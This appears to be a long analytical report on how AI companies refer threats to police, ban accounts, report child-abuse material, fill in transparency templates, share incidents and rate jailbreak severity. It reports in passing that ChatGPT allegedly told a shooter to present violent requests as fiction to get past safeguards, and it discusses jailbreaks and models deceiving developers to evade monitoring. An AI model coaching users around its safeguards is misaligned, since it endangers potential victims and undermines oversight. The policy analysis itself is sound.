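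The other story OpenAI linked to is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida case that may be the same one, in which a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, adds that he described a plan to wait for her in a car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought several guns.

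These messages included a target, a means and a date, so the case would have met even a strict test. OpenAI told the FBI, which told local investigators. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he had not owned any guns, so even a detailed plan can contain invented parts. We also can't tell from his guilty plea whether he would have carried out the plan.

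### Should companies refer more people?

The first argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attacker may kill several people, while many mistaken reports end with an unpleasant visit from the police. The formula for deciding when to block a request also applies here. If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, a company should report anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying one out. A test of imminent and credible risk presumably requires a much higher chance.

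The police may also have information that the company lacks. OpenAI knew that a user had described gun violence, and the RCMP knew that a young woman in Tumbler Ridge had been through repeated mental health crises. Each fact would have meant more alongside the other. But earlier police contact had not prevented the shooting, and we can't know whether a call from OpenAI would have.

But attackers are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them, as they can among the flags from an accurate classifier. Lowering the threshold for reporting makes this worse, because the added cases are usually weaker than those the company already reports. The figures below are invented.

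| Group of referrals | People reported | Real dangers | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Added by a looser threshold | 1,800 | 20 | 1.1% |
| Total with the looser threshold | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The company would report 89 more harmless people for each additional danger it found. The ratio across all referrals would be about 32 harmless people for each real danger, which understates how many the change adds. If the police could prevent only half of the additional attacks, the company would make 180 extra referrals for each attack prevented.

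Many of those harmless people would be plotting thrillers, replaying arguments or making angry threats they would never carry out. If reviewers ignore users' claims to be writing fiction, they will report novelists. But they can't dismiss everything presented as fiction, because users may make that claim to get past the safeguards, as ChatGPT reportedly advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to do.

A wrong referral can also do far more damage than a wrong block. Police visits to people in a mental health crisis sometimes end with officers injuring or killing them. A suspect may spend weeks in custody or lose a job before a court decides anything. The danger depends on how the local police and courts treat suspects, which is one reason OpenAI should say which countries receive its referrals.

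Finally, users who fear a report may stop talking about violent or suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT can suggest professional help only to people who are still using it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company's published referral test covers harm to others, so it shouldn't apply to most of these users. But the Florida man talked about killing both his ex-girlfriend and himself, and a frightened user may not know which conversations OpenAI refers. The published figures don't show how many people would stop seeking help.

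These objections are most persuasive against sending automated flags straight to the police or reporting someone over a few dark messages. They are weaker when trained investigators have reviewed an account closely, found a credible threat and banned the user. OpenAI could set a lower threshold for reporting that much smaller group without reporting everyone whose messages sound violent.

### Is there a duty to warn?

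OpenAI's choice of threshold doesn't settle whether the law should hold it responsible for a missed warning. US courts generally don't hold people liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the perpetrator or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and released him. He killed her about two months later. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient.

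OpenAI argues that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". A therapist is professionally trained and usually meets the patient, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users and knows most of them only through text. But OpenAI's position is closer to a therapist's for the few accounts its investigators examine, because it employs staff and consults mental health experts to judge whether those users are dangerous.

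OpenAI says it doesn't have the duty that therapists have, which its motion describes as applying to a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI's own referral test no longer requires the user to name a target, so in this respect it has voluntarily promised to do more than that duty requires of therapists.

A legal duty would also change the company's incentives. If victims could easily sue over an attacker the company failed to report, but wrongly reported users could rarely sue, the company would tend to report too many people. Without a duty, the company may face few consequences for failing to report an attacker unless the public finds out. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, sees Tumbler Ridge as a sign of the risks of self-regulation. He told NPR that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them.

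Existing laws mostly permit warnings about violence without requiring them. US online services must report child sexual abuse material they find, but no equivalent federal rule covers ordinary threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but even if it does, this exception would allow a warning. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has also long had an emergency exception.

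These exceptions could matter if companies lower their reporting thresholds, because a provider would find it harder to call a case an emergency when the person might become violent in a year. A law requiring such reports would therefore also have to make clear that the company may disclose the messages.

OpenAI's commitments to Canada are promises in a letter, so they don't create the general reporting rule that Marple has in mind. Such a rule would be hard to write. A law limited to threats with a target, a means and a date would be fairly easy to apply but would miss many vague warnings, while covering any "concerning" conversation would encourage companies to send almost everything to the police to sort through.

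### Telling a parent or a friend

A company can also contact people other than the police, such as a teenager's parents. Since the fall of 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message, push notification or all three. Parents can't read the conversations, and the notice contains only what they need to support the teenager's safety.

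In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a *trusted contact* to be notified when the user may need extra support. This leaves the user with more control than a police referral does, and a friend may be able to help without frightening them. The contact also knows things about the user's life that a reviewer can't learn from a chat.

Both kinds of notice work only if someone has set them up in advance. OpenAI introduced its parental controls after it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. Corley noted that she had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, but a notice would still have required a linked parent. Someone planning violence also has little reason to choose a trusted contact.

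The notices are mainly meant for users in distress, but when a user threatens others, relatives may be in danger. The first victims in Tumbler Ridge were members of the shooter's family, and the alleged target in Brazil was the suspect's son. A notice can warn relatives, but it can also start a confrontation they aren't equipped to handle. Contacting the family is therefore a poor substitute for calling the police when a threat is immediate.

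In October, OpenAI announced another response that doesn't require telling anyone. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user keeps fixating on hurting another person. This stops the user from getting more help in that chat, but a reviewer might need more of the conversation to judge how serious the threat is.

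## What companies publish, and how to read it

OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its total of police referrals. A count can be hard to interpret even with several years of figures, as Anthropic's record of banned accounts shows.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives, and bans it reverses on appeal. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The *overturn rate* in the last column is the share of appeals that led Anthropic to reverse a ban.

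| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year. Claude may have had many more users, but Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting violations, or less careful about which accounts it bans. And people who expect a ban often open many accounts, so one new check on sign-ups could greatly increase bans even if few more people were involved.

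The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses of Claude. For the second half of 2025, it added its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. Someone who breaks the region rule may never have asked for anything harmful. But these grounds were already on the page when the count was 1.45 million, so the new wording can't explain the later jump by itself. Anthropic may have begun to enforce the region rule more strictly in 2026, but it doesn't break down bans by reason, so we can't check.

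The overturn rate roughly tripled in the same half-year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. A single faulty filter could also have banned thousands of people whom Anthropic later reinstated together. Delays between appeals and decisions probably explain little of the increase. At the previous overturn rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 overturns, 29,000 fewer than there were. Delays could account for that difference only if more than half of the 52,000 appeals from late 2025 were still undecided at the end of the year and later succeeded.

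### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

These figures spread widely in October 2026, after a wave of bans angered developers. The low success rate could mean that valid appeals are being rejected, or that nearly all the bans were correct. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, took it as a sign that appeals are almost useless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one guilty one. It assumes that most people who appealed were heavy users and developers, but Anthropic has published nothing about who they were.

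About 11 million of the bans never led to an appeal, and the people who do appeal aren't a random sample. A developer who has lost a paid account full of work has a strong reason to appeal, whereas someone with a free account may open another. A spammer might appeal every ban in the hope that some are overturned.

To estimate the number of wrongful bans from the 42,000 overturns, we would need to know what share of wrongly banned users appeal and win. The table is based on the assumption that every overturn corrected a real mistake.

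| Wrongly banned users who appeal and win | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.5% |
| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

The wrongful share equals the overturn rate only in the 3.5% row. In that row, wrongly banned users appeal as often as everyone else, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Some overturns may be second chances for people who did break a rule, in which case all the estimates are too high.

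Anthropic could learn far more by having reviewers check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If about 10% of the bans were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would measure that share to within about 1.3 percentage points.

The next ban count will be hard to compare with this one. Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). New rules followed on November 12. According to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), they prohibit networks of fake websites that aim to influence search engines and AI answers, but drop a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The count for the second half of 2026 will therefore combine about nineteen weeks under the old rules with seven under the new ones. It presumably won't include milder penalties,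 such as the warnings and throttled access that Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives another measure of misuse. Customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. This figure is at least a share of a total rather than a raw count, but it weights customers by how much they spend. One large reseller could outweigh a million free accounts, so the revenue share could fall while the number of bans rises.

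### Reports of child sexual abuse

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI's referrals over threats of violence are separate and voluntary.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. MediaPost, citing Wired, puts the 2025 figure at about 80 times that of the first half of 2024, which implies about 940 reports in that period.

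None of these figures is a count of offenders. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and it counts later additions to a report as new reports. One report can also contain several images. Across all companies, 48% of the 29.4 million images sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

Anthropic's numbers are smaller but have grown faster. It reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the next half-year and 5,005 in the one after that. For the first half of 2026 it gives 15,079 reports, a different unit. It also breaks this total down for the first time:

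| How Anthropic found the material | Reports |
|---|---|
| Matches with known images | 12,614 |
| A classifier that looks for new images | 2,018 |
| Other cases, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |
| Sum of the three | 14,825 |
| Total that Anthropic gives | 15,079 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the 254 missing reports. They are under 2% of the total, so they hardly affect the trend, but a reader can't tell whether they belong to a fourth category or are a mistake.

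Judging by the breakdown, most of the growth probably didn't come from classifiers, which Anthropic first mentioned in its figures for late 2025, when the count rose eightfold. Known images alone produced 12,614 reports in early 2026, about 20 times the 613 pieces from a year earlier, when Anthropic mentioned no other method. Even allowing for the change of unit, that increase suggests other causes, such as more users uploading images, wider scanning or a longer list of known images.

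A new law can also change a count. Since 2024, the REPORT Act has required companies to report child sex trafficking as well. Online platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the rise directly to the Act. OpenAI's figures may soon change because the company released a new detection tool in November 2026 (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

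### Amazon and the "Generative AI" box

Readers can badly misinterpret these counts, as a misunderstanding about Amazon shows. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports that companies had marked as related to AI, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of the reports, none of which concerned AI-generated images. They came from Amazon's scans of its AI training data for known images of real victims. NCMEC's form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for AI-generated images, for known images in training data, and for users who upload an image or ask a model to create one. Nobody outside Amazon could easily tell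 which of these applied to its reports until Bloomberg investigated six months later.

Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", so a high percentage of the matches weren't abuse images. That may be sensible for cleaning training data, where wrongly discarding a harmless picture does little harm, but it is a poor way to decide what to report, because each false match takes up investigators' time. Amazon's reports also contained neither the file nor its hash, the digital fingerprint that would have let NCMEC check the match.

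For 2025 as a whole, NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million AI-related reports and has since published a breakdown:

| Type of report | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse images with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate images from uploads and text prompts | 30,000 |
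| Material that others found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming in chats | 3,000 |

The clearest cases of AI-generated abuse images make up under 0.5% of the total. The real number could be higher, since some of the 133,000 unclear reports may belong in this group. The problem still matters even if the share is small, because altering pictures of real children with AI harms those children too.

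One company's reporting practice can easily distort the national total. The Washington Times (2026) reports that eight companies filed 81% of everything NCMEC received.

### The EU's common template

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish how they moderate content. Since July 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required companies to use standard spreadsheets to report government orders, user complaints and their own actions, sorted by type of content. Companies must publish figures for 2026, the first full calendar year under these rules, by the end of February 2027.

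OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that the reported data may not be directly comparable between services or even between years. For chatbots, this warning is a better guide than the European Commission's claim that the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

The categories mostly suit services where people publish posts or sell goods. Mercedes-Benz (2026) and the trading platform eToro (2025) use the same list as OpenAI and Anthropic. Several entries fit private conversations with a chatbot badly:

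| Entry in the template | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|
| Violence, with subcategories such as incitement and trafficking | A user who privately asks for help with an attack isn't inciting anyone |
| Unsafe or prohibited products | A user who asks how to make a poison isn't selling one |
| Content that breaks the platform's terms | An account in an unsupported country may contain nothing objectionable |
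| Suspension of the service | OpenAI also enters warnings here, although a warned user can carry on |

A company can file requests that fit no category under "other" and add an explanation, but two companies may then sort the same request differently. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) acknowledges that the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

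The counting rules also cause confusion. If a user shares an illegal image through ChatGPT, OpenAI may disable the link and close the account, which counts as two actions for one image. OpenAI records each complaint under the category the complainant chose, even if its reviewers find a different violation.

OpenAI calculates a category's response time as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 complaints with a median of 1 hour, and another has three with a median of 99 hours. OpenAI's method gives 50 hours for the category, although it handled about half of all the complaints within an hour.

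Most refusals and blocks probably never enter these reports. The actions OpenAI listed for 2024 include closing accounts, disabling shared links, hiding search results and removing custom versions of ChatGPT from its store, but not refusing a question in a private chat. OpenAI's 2025 report covers ChatGPT and a few other products for users in the EU, but doesn't list the API. The student whose homework app sent a chapter on viruses through an API would therefore be missing, even if the provider were OpenAI and the student lived in the EU.

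Anthropic's report covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. It counts moderation actions and describes the model's training separately. Its figures include both banned accounts and web addresses that Anthropic told its search supplier to block.

Under the DSA, companies must also report how accurate their automated moderation is. For 2024, OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how well a classifier combines precision with recall. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.50 to 0.71, and OpenAI's report gives neither score. Even with both scores, readers couldn't work out the error rate in live traffic.

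Outside tests can reveal problems that the template may hide. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU form to submit 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI replied to one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used a single account. But a company that calculated its median response time only from answered complaints could ignore most complaints and still look fast.

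Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter rules, including a report every six months. Anthropic said it was well below that number in October 2025. OpenAI's position is less clear. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) explains that the law treats platforms and search engines differently, and ChatGPT has features of both. The Commission has considered whether the stricter rules should apply to ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI publishes an EU user figure for ChatGPT's search feature, but it is a poor basis for calculating moderation rates because the moderation data cover all of ChatGPT.

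### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Microsoft and Meta run chatbots alongside much older products, so company-wide totals are of little use for studying AI. Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but not what share of them involve AI, according to Wired's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A report from Microsoft could concern a file on OneDrive or a request to Copilot, and one from Meta could come from Instagram or Meta's chatbot. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the services the EU had designated as very large, which included Search and YouTube but not the Gemini app.

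Of the 485,000 AI-related reports of early 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 and OpenAI about 75,000. That leaves roughly 30,000 for all other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, which is a rough upper limit for any one of them. The number may be small because people rarely misuse these companies' AI products in this way, because the companies scan less, or because they don't tick the AI box.

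The best public evidence about xAI, the maker of Grok, concerns the quality of its reports. NCMEC named xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC can't send a report to the right local police force without a location, so a company could file thousands of reports without helping many children. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

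Meta publishes useful estimates of the prevalence of some harmful content on Facebook and Instagram, based on samples of what people see. A chatbot company would have to sample private conversations to make similar estimates.

### Two reports due in 2027

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to violence and similar problems, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing specific figures, such as the number of bans, the number of police referrals in each country, or how often it misjudges a user's age.

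The timing will make the first report hard to use as a baseline. On October 30, OpenAI said that the feature for ending chats with users who fixate on violence would begin rolling out within weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it may also temporarily pause the accounts of people whose chats it ends repeatedly. Suppose the feature ends 10,000 chats a month but runs only in December of the first reporting period. The first report would show 10,000 ended chats and the second, covering six full months, would show 60,000, even though the monthly rate had not changed. Monthly figures would keep readers from mistaking this for an increase.

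ChatGPT's age checks will produce a count much like Anthropic's count of overturns. OpenAI estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. The number who do so would be a minimum for how many adults are misclassified, since it would leave out those who don't bother. It would also leave out all the teenagers whom the system takes for adults.

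California will require a different figure. Under Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, operators of *companion chatbots* must report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they directed users to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. The law defines these chatbots broadly, as systems that hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The count covers notices to users, not reports to the police.

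A high number of notices could mean that many users are in distress, that the chatbot is good at recognising distress, or that it shows a hotline number even to users who are only discussing a sad novel. If ChatGPT showed one notice a week to each of the roughly 1.2 million users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would issue about 62 million a year worldwide. A company with the same users and a detector that missed half of these cases would report 31 million, and a reader might wrongly conclude that its users were safer. The law doesn't require companies to report their number of users or conversations, which would at least allow a comparison between large and small companies.

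### The smallest useful set of figures

OpenAI already gives more context for one kind of record, government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for details such as names and payment information. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, affecting 307 accounts.

To interpret a count of bans, blocks or flags, an outsider needs at least

1. the count itself, with its unit, period and the action it covers
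2. the total number of accounts or requests in the same products and period
3. the share of the actions that were correct, from a random sample that includes cases nobody appealed
4. an estimate of the violations the company missed, from a sample of unflagged accounts or conversations
5. after any change to the rules or detectors, the count that the old version would have produced.

The invented figures below are for a company that keeps the same rules but introduces a new detector in the second half of the year.

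| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Active accounts | 20 million | 25 million |
| Correct bans in a random sample of 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Estimated violators missed | 95,000 | 78,000 |
| Bans the old detector would have made | 100,000 | 125,000 |

Misuse grew only as fast as the number of users, even though the headline would be that bans doubled. Adding the correct bans to the missed violators gives about 190,000 violators in the first half and 238,000 in the second, or 0.95% of accounts both times. The new detector caught 67% of violators instead of 50%, but wrongful bans rose from about 5,000 to 40,000. Users could reasonably object to that tradeoff, but they couldn't learn of it from the number of bans alone.

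The estimate of missed violators is the hardest to produce, because reviewers have to look at the accounts of people who have given no cause for suspicion. If a company worries that publishing its miss rate for a dangerous category would encourage attackers, it could publish one figure for several categories combined. If it can't justify making the estimate at all, the old detector's count is a partial substitute. That count rose by 25%, the same as the number of accounts, which suggests misuse hadn't become more common, unless abusers had learned to avoid the old detector.

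## Sharing incidents between companies and with governments

Totals published twice a year are too slow for some of what the records contain. A new jailbreak may work on several companies' models the day someone finds it, and people banned by one company often move to another. So companies also share individual cases with one another and with governments. Some laws now require this, but only for events that meet their definition of an incident, which leaves out almost everything a guardrail stops.

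### Does a blocked attempt count?

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the grant application for altering a virus. The attempt was arguably a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but failed or was stopped by a safeguard in time. None of the three main reporting laws would have required Anthropic to report the block, even if all of them had been in force.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a *critical safety incident*. The law lists four kinds:

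1. someone gets at a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
4. a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

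A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is hurt, and it concerns the model's behaviour, not the user's. So even a thousand requests from one user for help with a weapon would not be a reportable incident if the model refused them all.

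New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. The June 2025 version of its RAISE Act covered theft of a model's weights, critical failures of controls and some other events in which nobody was hurt, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Amendments then replaced this with a definition close to California's, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

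The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report *serious incidents*. These are events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines and extends reporting to serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. It treats other near misses as a reason to reassess a model's risks, but doesn't require companies to report each one.

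| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, an authority such as the police) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
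| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Similar to California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Near misses covered | A model that deceives its developer | The same | Serious cybersecurity breaches |

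A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU for hiding an incident, compared with $1 million in California.

There is a good argument for leaving most blocks out of required incident reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that broad definitions would make serious cases harder to find, and suggests that companies share near misses, false positives and other early signs voluntarily. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow reporting requirement. But if every flag counted as an incident, the classifier in the ten-million-conversation example would generate almost 11,000 reports a week, most of them false alarms.

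The argument is much weaker for rare events. A jailbreak that defeats all of a company's safeguards but is reported before anyone uses it is a very serious near miss. A few such reports a year wouldn't overwhelm any agency. New York's original bill might well have covered such jailbreaks as critical failures of a control.

Even narrow laws seem to have made companies more organised. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any incident-reporting framework at OpenAI. OpenAI now has one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes steps for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI describes the document as focused on specific regulatory obligations.

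### What companies share voluntarily

The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, each limited to serious risks that are distinctive to advanced AI:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them
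- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A company that receives a jailbreak through the agreement may use it only for safety and security, for example to test its own model or train a better filter. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement to develop resources on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but the update doesn't give the number of reports or describe any fixes, so outsiders have little evidence for judging that claim.

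The covert platform for virus researchers shows why such an agreement could be useful. The platform used a competitor's model as a backup, and that competitor had as much reason as Anthropic to know about it. The case fits the agreement quite well because it involved unauthorised access and a biological risk. The fake grassroots posts in Kenya, which Anthropic found through a tip from OpenAI, don't clearly fit any of the three categories. Investigators still need ordinary contacts at other companies for much of their work.

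The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 to help companies share information about child sexual exploitation. Companies send it *signals* about accounts and material that broke their rules, such as email addresses, usernames, web links, digital fingerprints of known images, and offenders' code words. Other members can then search their own services for matches. In the pilot, the file-hosting company MEGA shared links that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. The Tech Coalition describes a signal as a clue, not proof, so each company has to investigate before it acts. Lantern doesn't replace the reports that US law requires companies to send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

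Two public collections cover a wider range of harm. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose definition of an incident includes events that nearly caused harm. One entry concerns OpenAI's decision not to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and reproduces O'Leary's whole letter to the Canadian minister. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. It also tracks *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

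Both collections are meant to include near misses, but they depend on someone making the event public, so they will almost never include a request that a filter blocks in a private chat. Companies can still learn from the cases that are included, and the OECD encourages this. A questionnaire in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks companies whether they use incident reports, including those that other organisations share.

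A US executive order of June 2, 2026 created another channel, an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part. It also says it will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response so officials can test them, and provide its threat reports before publishing them.

| Scheme | What companies or others send | Who receives it | Protection |
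|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Confidentiality and limits on use |
| Lantern | Signals about accounts and material | Participating companies | Membership rules, and review before action |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near harm | Everyone | None, since the entries are public |
| OECD monitor | Nothing directly, since software searches the news | Everyone | None, for the same reason |
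| US clearinghouse | Cybersecurity vulnerabilities | Federal agencies | Depends on the agencies' rules and existing law |

None of these schemes gives researchers or regulators a confidential collection of near misses from all the main companies. The Forum comes closest, but only its members see what they share.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

A government that receives a report of a jailbreak also has to decide how seriously to take it. Software engineers have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. AI companies had no similar scale when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The four criteria that Anthropic then proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others were meant to fill this gap.

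Anthropic soon turned these criteria into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which SecurityBrief UK reported on July 3. The scale runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores each criterion and adds up the scores.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Experts work much faster, with severe consequences if misused |
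| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if the company can't fix the problem soon.

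Anthropic's examples involve Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a record of the level should include the date and the tools the assessor used for comparison. Without them, a fall in the average level over a year could mean that either safeguards or ordinary hacking tools had improved.

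The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would probably score very low, because weaker models could do the same things. So the scale supports Anthropic's side of its dispute with the government. The scale could still be right, but this is a reason not to let developers grade their own failures. The ban on lowering a level gives limited protection, because a developer can still underestimate the capability gain in its first rating. Outsiders can check that estimate for publicly available models by running the same task.

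Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The rating has a better chance of becoming common practice with the Forum's support than one company's draft would, but the Forum's six members would be writing the standard for judging their own products.

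### The false tip in Philadelphia

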